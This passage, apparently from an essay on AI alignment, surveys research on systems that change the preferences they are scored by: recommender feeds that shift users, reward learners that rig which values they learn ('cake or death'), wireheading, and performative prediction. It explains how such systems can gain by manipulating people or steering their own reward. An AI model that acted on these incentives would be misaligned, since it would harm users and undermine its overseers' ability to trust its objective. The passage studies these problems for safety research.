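Bob falls just outside the theorem because he recovers when the videos stop, but the same pattern holds for him. Under real-time reward, a stronger first objection only lengthens the horizon the system needs for showing the videos to score higher. Showing them earns −100 instead of 10 at the first step, which puts the system 110 points behind. It then makes up 90 points at each later step, so it is ahead by the third. If Bob's first objection were a hundred times as strong, at −10,000, showing the videos would still score higher at any horizon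 of 113 steps or more.

The theorem does not imply that the influence is bad. A system that taught a lonely man to enjoy company could meet the same condition. The theorem is also about the best policies, which a real system may never find.

An obvious remedy is to make the system plan fewer steps ahead. It then has no incentive for influence that takes more steps to work than it considers, and it has less time to make up for any reward it gives up through other kinds of influence. But it also ignores the later losses from influence that brings immediate reward.

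In the clickbait example, a misleading headline gets a click now but leaves the reader disillusioned with everything the site recommends afterwards. A system that plans only one step ahead always picks that headline, while a longer horizon lets it take the lost trust into account. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

Lengthening the planning horizon can remove one kind of influence and add another. A system that plans far enough ahead to give up clickbait may also plan far enough ahead to find that making users addicted increases its total reward. Sometimes a given kind of influence is optimal only within a range of horizons. In one constructed example, doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influencing the person loses 10 points at each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each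 step. Influence is the best policy only at horizons from 6 to 15 steps.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. Suppose a video site chooses each video by its predicted effect on the length of the whole visit. The system seems short-sighted because it makes one choice at a time. But its engineers keep retraining the predictor on the visits its choices produced, and each round improves the policy for the whole visit. If the predictions are accurate enough, the process ends with the policy a long-horizon planner would find. Carroll and colleagues add that accurate predictions are hard to make and that real recommenders are more complicated.

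### A veto for every possible self

The goals so far either accept whatever influence raises the score or try to rule influence out. But people use tutors and therapists precisely in order to change. ParetoUD (for "Pareto" and "unambiguous desirability") tries to allow for this without deciding which changes are good. It lets the system influence a person only if every state of mind that she could reach rates the policy at least as high as inaction:

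$$EU_{\theta}(\pi) \;\geq\; EU_{\theta}(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

As before, *EU<sub>θ</sub>* is the expected total by the standards of θ. Some passing policies may be better than others, so the system must also choose one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better by the standards of one state of mind and at least as good by the standards of all the others.

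The test works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher and whom the system can persuade either way. The cook would prefer to have become a cook and the teacher a teacher, so no policy is best for every possible Taylor. But both of them, and the undecided Taylor, think staying undecided is the worst outcome, so persuading Taylor either way passes the test. The test also doesn't require comparing one self's points with another's, which is an advantage over adding them up.

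Doing nothing is the only policy that passes in Bob's case. Every step of videos leaves the original Bob 110 points worse off than doing nothing would, so he vetoes any policy that includes one. Derek's assistant must leave him alone too, because Derek the unhappy poet objects. A single objecting self can block a policy, so the more states of mind a person could reach, the more possible vetoes there are.

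Some of these vetoes seem undeserved. Θ contains every state of mind that some policy could produce, so even a fanatic whom only a reckless system would create can veto a policy. For example, suppose Bob's feed was full of conspiracy videos before the system arrived, so that doing nothing would leave them there. A policy that removed them would be worse by the influenced Bob's standards, so it would fail the test.

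The test can also permit a doubtful plan, such as frightening Charlie about dehydration. The original Charlie likes the plan because he would drink the two units he wanted, and the more anxious versions of him like it because they want even more water. His anxiety doesn't count against the plan, apparently because it lowers the worried Charlie's rating of every outcome equally, including inaction. Carroll and colleagues describe this result as hard to assess. It shows that a person can suffer from a change even if all of their possible selves approve of it.

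They suggest that when only inaction passes, a designer may want to ask whether anyone should build the system at all. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which takes up the model, concludes that robustness "collapses alignment into triviality" without some further way to evaluate changes in preference. It treats influence as unavoidable and not bad in itself, and argues that designers should govern it rather than aim for neutrality. This approach makes it possible to build useful systems again, but it gives up the guarantee that made the veto attractive, and somebody must then decide which of Bob's possible selves to overrule.

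### Same numbers, different story

A different formula might avoid the choice by treating Bob's state of mind as part of the state of the world, along with the weather and the contents of his feed. A single, unchanging reward function would then take his current state of mind as an input. Since this looks like an ordinary MDP, it seems to need no decision about whose values count.

Carroll and colleagues answer that the designer then either makes the decision without stating it or leaves it open. The most natural reading of such a function is that Bob judges each step by his state of mind at that step, which is real-time reward with all the problems already described. If the function can work differently, the designer must still say how it should account for Bob's different states of mind. The new notation also makes it harder to express what the original Bob thinks of a day that the influenced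 Bob would enjoy, which matters a good deal.

They also prove that once a designer has chosen a goal, she can rewrite any dynamic reward problem as an ordinary MDP. The state records everything that has happened so far, and the only reward comes at the end, equal to the score that her goal assigns to the whole history. Both versions have the same best policies. Ordinary MDPs are therefore expressive enough, but the proof assumes that she has already chosen the goal.

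The right choice may also depend on facts that the model leaves out. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she rates a nudge −100 and being left alone 10. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she rates a nudge 100 and being left alone −100, and she thinks the trainer should nudge her even when she is tired and doesn't want it.

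Diana's case has the same numbers and structure as Bob's, with the trainer's nudges in place of the conspiracy videos and the energetic Diana in place of the converted Bob. Yet many people who would protect the original Bob would side with the energetic Diana. Carroll and colleagues do not insist on that verdict, because the tired Diana may have good reasons for wanting to be left alone. They claim that if the trainer should nudge Diana and the feed should leave Bob alone, no rule based only on the mathematical structure can give both answers.

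A designer could write one rule for exercise and another for conspiracy theories. This works for a product that does one thing. But a social media feed influences people's hobbies, travel plans and politics at once, and nobody can write a rule for every kind of influence in advance.

The best objection is that the numbers describing Bob and Diana are incomplete, since they would differ if they captured everything that matters. Carroll and colleagues concede that the argument depends partly on this incompleteness, but think that in practice a system that learns from people's feedback will often be unable to tell such cases apart. Bob and Diana may both say "I would rather not" with equal force. The missing information may be how their new values came about. We might distrust Bob's because false videos produced them, and trust Diana's because she has tried exercising. Tests of legitimate value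 change use facts of this kind.

### What the model leaves out

The examples are tiny, with two or three states of mind and made-up numbers. One counterexample is enough to show that a goal can fail, so these simplifications don't weaken the main negative result. But the examples can't show how often real systems meet such cases or how much harm results. Whether a policy counts as a failure is also partly a matter of opinion, and Carroll and colleagues say that their verdicts are their own.

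They assume that the designer already knows all the reward functions and what causes a person to move between them. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, since choosing a goal remains hard even with perfect information. They are right about that, but a real system would also have the separate problem of learning a person's values while its own actions were affecting them.

The model also defines change broadly. A person's reward function is whatever the best available learning method would infer about her in her current state of mind. The participants in the kidney study, who sometimes reversed their answers to repeated questions, could therefore appear to have several reward functions even if they had only been careless. A designer who applied the model to such data without removing the noise would find conflicts between selves where there are none.

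People also have wishes about their own wishes, which the model cannot directly represent. Its reward functions rate actions and events, but not changes in a person's state of mind. Bob therefore has no way to rate becoming someone who loves the videos separately from the videos themselves. The same problem arises for a woman who hates the gym but wishes she liked it. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions rate such changes. Charlie could then object to being frightened, but this might not settle Bob's case, because the influenced Bob could be sincerely glad that he had changed.

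The model also covers only one person, though Carroll and colleagues expect that it would extend to a society whose combined preferences change. The incentives would probably carry over. Carroll and colleagues cite a model of collective choice by Parkes and Procaccia (2013), in which the best policy may begin with actions that everyone dislikes if these bring people's later preferences into agreement. Similarly, a planning system might annoy all ten residents beside the car park for a year if this led them to want the same thing, because they would then be easier to satisfy.

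The most serious gap is that many systems have no "do nothing" action. The definition of influence depends on one, and so do three of the eight goals: natural shifts reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD.

A recommender feed has to show its users something, so its designers must decide what counts as doing nothing. Researchers studying how platforms amplify content have compared feeds with newest-first posts, random recommendations, other recommenders and no platform at all. The same feed can count as influencing users under one of these baselines but not under another. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction because a site that ranks content by votes would probably show it, and they call this choice somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait were the default instead, showing ordinary news would count as influence.

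They still think the baseline is useful for theory, and that designers should be especially careful where it is hard to define. The German surveys had a similar difficulty because they compared East Germans with West Germans, who also lived under a state that ran schools and paid pensions. The comparison could show what difference one government made relative to another, but not what either population would have valued if no government had shaped its surroundings. Designers would face the same problem with a system that had run a town for twenty years.

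## A learner that can influence the answer it seeks

Carroll and colleagues assumed a designer who already knew everything a person could come to want. A real system has to learn this, usually by asking people or watching what they choose, and it keeps acting while it learns. Some of its actions change the answers it will get. If some answers make it easier to score highly, the system can raise its score by steering what it learns toward those answers.

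Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, calls this motivated value selection. A machine that learns values already has some while it learns others, because without any it would have no reason to act or learn. If it can also predict how people will reply, it can get answers that suit its existing values by choosing whom to ask, asking when they are tired, or adjusting the wording of the question. People's answers vary enough to make this possible. In the kidney study, participants sometimes reversed their answers without anyone trying to make them.

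### Cake or death

Armstrong borrows his main example from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent doesn't know whether it ought to bake cakes or kill people, and gives each view a 50 percent chance of being correct. It can bake one cake, which earns one point if baking is right, or kill three people, which earns three points if killing is right. Before acting, the agent can ask its programmers, whose answer settles which view is correct.

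If it doesn't ask, it stays undecided and causes three deaths, because half of 3 is more than half of 1. It expects 1.5 points. If it asks, it is equally likely to hear either answer, and will then bake one cake or cause three deaths accordingly. A careless design scores both of these futures by the agent's present, undecided values:

$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac12\times 1\right)+\tfrac12\left(\tfrac12\times 3\right)=1$$

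So the agent does not ask. The mistake is to judge a better-informed future self by what the agent knows now. If the design instead scores each future by the values the agent would hold in that future, asking is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2 points, and the agent asks.

This correction fails once the agent can predict the answer. Suppose earlier evidence has shown it that the programmers will say "cake". Asking leads to one cake, worth 1 point. Not asking leaves its values at half and half, so three deaths are still worth 1.5 points, and the agent does better by never asking. If cakes had been the easy option, it would have gained by getting somebody to say "cake", and would have given up some points to do so.

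Armstrong's remedy copies a rule of probability. Someone who expects tomorrow's forecast to make her more confident of rain should already be more confident today. For values, write *C*(*u*) for "*u* is the correct set of values". The rule is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C(u)\mid a)\big]=P(C(u))\quad\text{for every } u \text{ and every action } a$$

Armstrong calls this "conservation of expected ethics". An agent that foresees the answer "cake" must already believe that cake is right, so it no longer gains by avoiding the question. Answers can still change its views a great deal, as long as it cannot predict the direction of the change.

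The rule has a gap, though. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing but only one of the other, and will find out which is which before it acts. It expects 1.5 points. If a reliable source is about to tell it that the right option is the one it can make only one of, hearing this would lower its expectation to 1 point, so it has a reason to avoid hearing it. Yet the rule is satisfied, because cake and death would each still have a 50 percent chance of being right. Armstrong closes the gap by requiring the equation to hold given any further fact. He does not know how to design an agent that meets this condition, and thinks the condition may be too strong to be useful.

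He also offers a simpler design that compensates the agent for changing. When its values change from *u* to *v*, its new score becomes

$$v-\mathbb{E}(v\mid u\to v)+\mathbb{E}(u\mid u\to u)$$

Suppose an agent expects 40 points by its old values if they stay the same, and 50 by its new values if they change. If they change, an adjustment to its score subtracts 50 and adds 40, so the agent expects 40 either way and gains nothing by encouraging or blocking the change. But it will sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain by its present values. It may also have no reason to maintain the mechanism that updates its values.

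### Asking mother or father

Five years later, *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gave these problems exact definitions. In its example, a child asks one parent whether to aim to become a banker or a doctor, and the parent's answer is final. Banking is easier, so a child who aims for it earns 10 points, and one who aims for medicine earns 1.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if it only uncovers facts that the learner's actions cannot alter. Each possible world μ must determine, through some rule η, how likely each reward function *R* is to be the right one. The learner's conclusions must then follow from what it has found out about which world it is in:

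$$P(R\mid h,\rho)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h,\xi)$$

Here ρ is the learning process, *h* is everything the learner has done and observed, and ξ is what it believed at the start.

A process is riggable if the learner can change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. Write *e<sub>ρ</sub>*(*h*) for the average of the reward functions that the process still considers possible after *h*, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if

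$$\sum_{h}P(h\mid\pi,\xi)\,e_{\rho}(h)$$

comes out the same for every policy π, both at the start and from any later point.

Whether the child can rig the process depends on what it believes about its parents. If it knows that they agree but doesn't know which career they favor, asking either one only reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If it knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its career by choosing which parent to ask, and the process is riggable.

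In an intermediate case, each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The chance of hearing "banker" is then one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But in a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child makes banking the right career by asking the mother, or medicine by asking the father. No fact settled before the child asks determines which career is right in that world, so the process is still influenceable.

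Armstrong and colleagues use chess to show why this weaker kind of influence matters. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent earns a point if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent may reverse the rule so that it earns the point if its opponent wins. Either way, white and black each have a 50 percent chance of being the side that must win for the agent to earn the point, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will reverse the rule, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

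A riggable process can lead a learner to waste reward. Suppose the child loses one point by asking the mother, whichever career turns out to be right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point it gets by asking the father. Yet by either career's standard, the child loses a point it could have kept. The car park lessons have the same structure, since a month that nobody enjoys is worth it if it produces wishes that are easy to satisfy. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy certain to lose reward in this way.

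They also trained simulated agents on a small grid. Money lay to the north, worth 10 points if banking was right, and a stethoscope lay to the south, worth 1 if medicine was right. The father stood one square away, the mother two squares away, and every move lost the agent 0.1 points. They treated the mother's answer as correct. The ordinary agent gave both careers an even chance until it asked somebody. The researchers compared it with a "counterfactual" agent, whose goal was whatever the mother would say if asked.

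| What the agent knows beforehand | What the ordinary agent learns to do | Its score by its own goal | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either | Asks the father because he is nearer, and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

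The middle row is "cake or death" again. The agent has enough information to work out that medicine is right, but asking would turn a 50% chance of 10 points into a certain 1 point. In the first row, the agent makes a trip to hear an answer it could have predicted, because banking counts in full only after it hears the answer.

### The envelope

Armstrong and colleagues use an envelope to explain the remedy that the counterfactual agent in the table uses. If we tell an agent to maximise the reward that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago, the goal is safe because the agent can't change the past. If we instead tell it to maximise whatever reward the envelope contains an hour from now, it can write its own note. The remedy is to specify the reward that the envelope would have contained in an hour if we had never turned the agent on. The agent can still write a note, but the note is no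 evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

Any learning process can be made uninfluenceable in this way. The designer picks a default policy π, and the right reward function in each world is what the original process would have learnt if the agent had followed π there:

$$P(R\mid\eta_{\pi},\mu)=\sum_{h}P(h\mid\pi,\mu)\,P(R\mid h,\rho)$$

Someone has to choose that default, and the choice can determine which answer counts as correct. In the grid, the default was to walk straight to the mother, so her answer was the correct one. If the default had been to walk to the father, the ordinary agent in the bottom row would have been right every time.

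The remedy also makes it harder to correct mistakes. Armstrong and colleagues accept that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, because the system can influence the people who modify it. The designers of an uninfluenceable process must therefore settle much in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to change.

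When people's values actually change, the envelope amounts to serving the values they would have developed without the system, which is one of the eight goals that Carroll and colleagues compared. A wish that the system helped someone form then does not count, even if the system did so by telling her something true.

Preventing rigging also does not prevent influence. A child who asks the parent who will give the answer they want rigs the process without changing anyone's mind. Charlie's assistant had nothing left to learn about how much water he wanted, but it still had a reason to frighten him.

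### Leaving the score alone but not the people

A system might also raise its score by tampering with whatever calculates that score, which researchers call wireheading. Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) separates an easy version of this problem from a hard one.

A standard reinforcement learner predicts how much reward it will receive and acts to increase that amount. Breaking into the reward counter and setting it to a million would raise its prediction, so it has a reason to do this if it can. Demski calls this the easy problem because a change of design removes it. The system should judge each plan with its present scoring rule instead of predicting what the rule will output later. Suppose the planner for the ten residents beside the car park considers rewriting its rule to give full marks for an empty field. The present rule would give that plan a low score because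 it leaves no resident better off, so the planner would reject it.

This approach judges the future by present values, as the careless design in "cake or death" did, but unlike that design, its present rule can include uncertainty about what people want. A planner that thinks residents are equally likely to want the meadow or the car park can then see that asking them would help it choose.

The hard problem is that the rule must still define what it means for a person to like a plan, and Demski argues that the system can usually manipulate whatever the definition refers to. If the planner's rule counts residents who are content with their street, the planner can raise its score without changing the rule, by teaching residents to like asphalt.

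Better training examples may not help. Demski imagines teaching a system what it means to build a bridge by showing it examples that people have labelled. The system could learn the intended idea or "whatever these people labelled as building a bridge", which fits the examples at least as well. More examples can't rule out the second reading, because the same people label those too. Similarly, a system meant to learn what residents want from their survey answers could instead learn what they will say.

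Demski discusses another design, an approval-directed agent, which picks each action by how much a person would approve of it and does not plan to maximise approval overall. It has no reason to spend a month changing people so that they approve later. But it relies on a learned model of human judgement that may be wrong, and because it can't plan ahead, it may lose out to systems that can. Like the myopic goal in Bob's case, it also leaves room for any influence that wins approval immediately.

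### A street that fills with parking

The problems discussed so far come from systems that gain by steering people. Values can also drift a long way when a system only gives people what they ask for.

As an illustration, suppose a planner decides what share of a street to use for parking. Call that share *a*, from 0 for none to 1 for the whole street. The share that residents want, *v*, depends partly on what they have:

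$$v=b+k\,a$$

Here *b* is what the residents would want if there were no parking, and *k* is how strongly supply shapes their wants. The planner surveys the residents, gives them exactly the share they ask for, and surveys them again. It doesn't plan ahead or try to persuade anyone.

Let *b* be 0.1 and *k* be 0.9, and start with no parking. Residents ask for 0.1 of the street and get it, then ask for 0.19, then 0.271. Unmet demand, *v* − *a*, is 0.1 at the first survey, 0.09 at the second and 0.081 at the third. The planner's record improves every time. The process stops at a fixed point, where the supply produces exactly the wants that it meets. Setting *v* equal to *a* gives

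$$v^{*}=\frac{b}{1-k}$$

With *k* = 0.9, this is the whole street.

| *k* | Wanted with no parking | Wanted once things settle | Dissatisfaction once settled | Dissatisfaction after a cut of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.01 |

Zero dissatisfaction shows that residents have the amount of parking they now want, so the planner isn't ignoring them or misreading the survey. But it can't show how much of that demand the planner created, because the figure is zero in all three rows. In the last row, parking that residents want only because they have it takes up nine-tenths of the street.

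A planner that stopped at 0.1, the residents' first request, would have done worse on this measure. With *k* = 0.9, residents would then want 0.19, leaving a permanent gap of 0.09. Anyone who compared the two planners by complaints alone would therefore prefer the one that paved the street.

To estimate *k*, somebody has to change the supply and observe how people's wants respond. The last column of the table shows how much dissatisfaction remains after the planner takes away 0.1 of the street and people's wants adjust. If hardly anyone minds for long, supply was shaping their wants. The end of communism in East Germany was a far larger change of this kind. Even an exact value of *k* would not tell us whether the change in wants was bad, because the equation would look the same if residents had learned from experience that parking made their lives easier.

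The example has a single fixed point only because its line is straight. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) retells a 1954 argument by the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and, separately, Herbert Simon. They asked whether a public forecast, such as an election poll, could still come true after people had reacted to it. On a square with the forecast along the bottom and the resulting outcome up the side, a forecast comes true where the outcome curve meets the diagonal. If the outcome changes without jumps, the curve must meet the diagonal at least once.

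The same drawing applies to supply and wants. It shows that there is at least one fixed point, but a curve that bends may have several, with nearly everyone content at each. The planner's starting point may then determine whether the town ends up with a meadow or a car park.

### A predictor that gains by being wrong

This loop occurs in machine learning whenever a model's predictions affect what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that predicts a high risk of default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Engineers usually respond to changing data by retraining the model, much as the planner kept repeating its survey.

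Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two places where retraining might aim to end. Write θ for the model's settings, *D*(θ) for the data that people produce once the model is in use, and ℓ for its error. A stable point is the best model for the data that it produces itself. An optimal point has the lowest error of any model after people have reacted to it:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(Z;\theta)\qquad
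\theta_{\text{optimal}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

Their own example is a biased coin. Each toss carries a label *X*, which is either +1 or −1. The model announces a chance of heads of ½ + θ*X*, but the announcement affects the coin, whose real chance is ½ + μ*X* + εθ*X*. The number μ is the coin's own bias, and ε is the strength of the model's influence. With squared error, the two points are

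$$\theta_{\text{stable}}=\frac{\mu}{1-\varepsilon}\qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}}=\frac{\mu}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The stable point has the same formula as in the street example, with μ in place of *b* and ε in place of *k*. For tosses labelled +1, with μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, the stable model predicts a 64.3 percent chance of heads, which matches the real chance. The optimal model predicts 75 percent, but the real chance is then only 67.5 percent. Its average error is still lower, at 0.2250 against 0.2296, because its exaggerated prediction makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

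Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a model's final error into learning, which is fitting the data as they are now, and steering, which is moving the data to where they are easier to fit. On the data that the stable model produces, the optimal model looks worse than the stable one, with an error of 0.2411. Steering then reduces that error by 0.0161. An engineer who tested the optimal model only on existing data would reject it, and would find no sign in those data that a better model existed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason.

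"Optimal" here means best for whoever operates the model. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) point out in *Performative Power* that a firm can reach the optimal point by steering people towards more predictable behaviour. The fully paved street is stable, and it is also optimal because no planner can get dissatisfaction below zero. Neither property therefore shows whether residents are better off.

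The distance between the two points depends on the setting. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the points stay close together if the model's influence is weak, the error doesn't change too sharply with the data, and the error curve has a well-defined bottom. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) likewise treats the stable point as a good approximation to the optimal one under certain assumptions. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) stresses that stable models can be far from optimal.

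Retraining may also never settle. Perdomo and colleagues show that it converges to a single stable point if ε is less than γ/β, where γ measures how strongly the error curve bends and β how strongly its slope reacts to the data. For the street, this condition is *k* < 1. When *k* = 1, residents want another tenth of the street after every survey until none of it is left. Perdomo and colleagues also give an example with no stable point, in which the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts ½ or more and 1 whenever it predicts less. Retraining then alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

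The reliability of satisfaction as evidence therefore depends on how far a system can move people. Hardt and colleagues call this performative power and define it as the largest average change in people's data that a firm could cause by any action open to it:

$$P=\sup_{f}\ \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{dist}(z(u),z_f(u))\big]$$

Here *U* is the group of people, *z*(*u*) is a person's data now, and *z<sub>f</sub>*(*u*) is what it would be if the firm took action *f*. If we measure residents' wants, and parking can take any share of the street, the planner's power once things have settled is 0, 0.4 and 0.9 for the three values of *k*. An outsider can find a lower limit for this power by measuring the effect of any one action, without knowing the firm's goal.

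Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with little power gains little by steering people, so it can do about as well by learning. In their model, two competing firms that offer interchangeable services can end up with no power, while a monopoly can have a great deal. A town planner is more like the monopoly, because residents can't easily switch to another one.

### Performative target shift

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) applies this work to human values and calls the result performative target shift. An AI system's actions may change the preferences and values by which people later judge it. For example, people who deal with AI systems every day may become more willing to accept machines that act on their own. Großmann presents this as a possibility and does not measure it.

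Großmann argues that alignment is not well defined because values shift in this way, people disagree about which values should count, and it is hard to find out what anyone wants. But a target that moves in response to a system can still be well defined. The coin's bias and the residents' wants both depend on the system, yet we can calculate the stable and optimal points exactly. The envelope even provides a target that the system cannot move. The shift leaves us with several precise targets instead of a single obvious one. Großmann's more careful wording, that human values "do not define a unique, static alignment target", is therefore right, but "not well-defined" goes too far. Choosing among these targets is the same problem that the designer had with Bob.

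Großmann also recommends judging a system against a target chosen in advance. Otherwise, almost any bad outcome could count as misalignment in hindsight. This follows negligence law, which judges an act by what people could have known at the time. The advice would keep target shift from affecting the verdict, but it requires a static goal, with all its drawbacks.

Großmann supports the two claims in the title mostly with other arguments. The argument that alignment is not solvable holds the target fixed and cites proofs that no general procedure can verify a complex system's behaviour in all conditions. These are worst-case results, as Großmann concedes, and they don't rule out success in restricted settings. The argument that alignment is not sufficient relies on feedback in society. In Ensign and colleagues' model of predictive policing, sending more police to an area produces more recorded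 crime there, which brings still more police. This happens even if the records are accurate wherever the police go. The street example supports the claim that alignment is not sufficient when goals are dynamic, because the planner did what residents asked at every step and still paved everything.

Großmann concludes that people should keep monitoring how AI systems affect society instead of relying on a single certificate. This is sensible because nobody is likely to know *k* before a system is in use. But satisfaction surveys would miss the problem on the street, where complaints fell every round and then stopped. Monitors would need records of what people wanted before the system arrived, a similar town without the system for comparison, or permission to vary what the system supplies and see whether people's wants change too.

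## Recommender feeds and the reward for changing users

Social media feeds run on recommender systems, which both measure what people want and help to shape it. A recommender system picks a few posts or videos for each user from a large stock, records which ones the user clicks, shares or watches, and uses that record to choose what to show next. Companies call this activity engagement and often train the system to increase it. The planner who kept adding parking had to survey the residents, whereas a recommender system collects new data with every click.

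Critics of these feeds often conflate three claims: that a feed could score higher by changing its users, that a feed in actual use has changed people because doing so raised its score, and that its users' values have changed permanently. Evidence for one claim may not settle the others. For example, a feed could make its users angrier by accident, without raising its score.

### How a feed can gain without a plan

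Suppose a woman clicks on 30 percent of the gardening posts she sees and 20 percent of the posts about political scandals. A site is testing two versions of its feed on people like her, one with ten gardening posts a day and the other with ten scandal posts. The gardening version gets three clicks a day on average. The scandal version gets two on the first day, but each day of scandals raises her click rate on scandal posts by one percentage point, so it gets 2.1 clicks on the second day and 2.2 on the third.

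| Length of the test | Clicks, gardening version | Clicks, scandal version |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 21 | 16.1 |
| Two weeks | 42 | 37.1 |
| Four weeks | 84 | 93.8 |

Engineers will keep the gardening version if they run the test for two weeks and the scandal version if they run it for four. The longer test favours the version whose earlier posts made her easier to please later, even though neither version plans ahead and nobody at the company has decided to change her. The length of the test acts as a horizon, and influence can increase reward when the horizon is long, as in the theorem about real-time reward.

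A feed can also gain by changing which people use it. If the scandals drive away people who only want gardening, average clicks per remaining user may rise even though nobody's tastes have changed. The residents' satisfaction would rise in the same way if the eight who disliked the car park moved to another town.

### A simulated news site

A system graded on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by steering its users as well as by learning about them. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when a learning system exploits this kind of influence. They say that an incentive to change users is present if changing them would raise the score. The incentive is hidden if the system would not learn to act on it even with unlimited training, perhaps because its training ignores later effects. Even when the incentive is not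 hidden, the system may be too weak to exploit it.

They built two very simple tests. In one, a learner guesses two random numbers each round. Both numbers average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. But if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for one, the other will be exactly zero in the next round, so a worse guess now makes the next round easier. In the other test, the learner plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round, while cooperating earns a full point more in the next. A learner graded only on the current round should always defect.

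Ordinary learners nearly always behaved as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners then often gave up points in the current round to make the next one easier. The scoring rule had not changed, and each learner still trained only on the current round, but learners that had made their own later rounds easier tended to score higher when the method chose which ones to copy. The four-week test selects the scandal version in the same way.

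Some learners failed the second test without any such selection. One simple type of learner, set to ignore the future, cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs. Its current move usually matched its previous one, so it credited its current cooperation with points earned by cooperating the round before.

The researchers also simulated a news site. Readers who see the top article become more interested in its topic, and how often they return depends on how much they like it. In 20 trials with 20 learners each, population-based training made accurate predictions sooner than ordinary training. It also changed readers' interests faster and further, and the readership typically shrank to a single type of reader after a few hundred steps. At equal accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training above 60 percent accuracy and less below it. This suggests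 that a system has to be fairly good at its task before it can exploit its influence.

Krueger and colleagues built the simulation so that its readers drift, so it is not evidence that real readers do. But it shows that changing the training method can increase the drift even when the goal stays the same. As a remedy, the researchers proposed rotating the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that whatever one learner did to make the future easier would benefit another. This greatly reduced the problem in the two small tests but did not work well on the news site.

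### A penalty for moving people

A company could instead estimate how a new feed would change people before using it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained a neural network on records of what users were offered and what they chose. The network learned to estimate users' preferences and how those preferences change. It could then simulate how the same users would change under an untried feed.

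To check such estimates, researchers need to know people's true preferences, which nobody can observe directly, so Carroll and colleagues used simulated users and 10,000 short records of their choices. If we picture each user's preference as a compass bearing, all the users started near 130 degrees. They then drifted towards preferences that they expected the feed to satisfy. Users chose less randomly near two other bearings, so a feed could get more engagement by moving them there.

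A feed trained to plan ahead for engagement drove users away from where they had started and gathered them in one region. A short-sighted feed moved them in the same direction, but less. The researchers then trained a feed on a different objective:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \hat r_t(u_t)+\hat r_t(u_0)+\hat r_t(u_t^{\text{rnd}})\right]$$

Here *r̂<sub>t</sub>*(*u*) is how engaging the item chosen at step *t* would be for someone with preferences *u*. The three terms correspond to the real-time, initial and natural shifts rewards, which are three of the eight goals in Bob's case. Random recommendations stand in for doing nothing. The last two terms penalize changing users' preferences, because a feed scores lower when it serves tastes that the user would not otherwise have had.

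| Preferences used to judge the items | Short-sighted feed, engagement only | Planning feed, engagement only | Planning feed with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The planning feed without a penalty got the most engagement, but the items it showed had slightly negative value by the users' original preferences. With the penalty, the total rose from 6.33 to 16.05 and engagement fell by about 30 percent. Carroll and colleagues describe that loss as slight, though a company funded by advertising might disagree. The higher total is less impressive than it looks because they trained the penalised feed to raise it.

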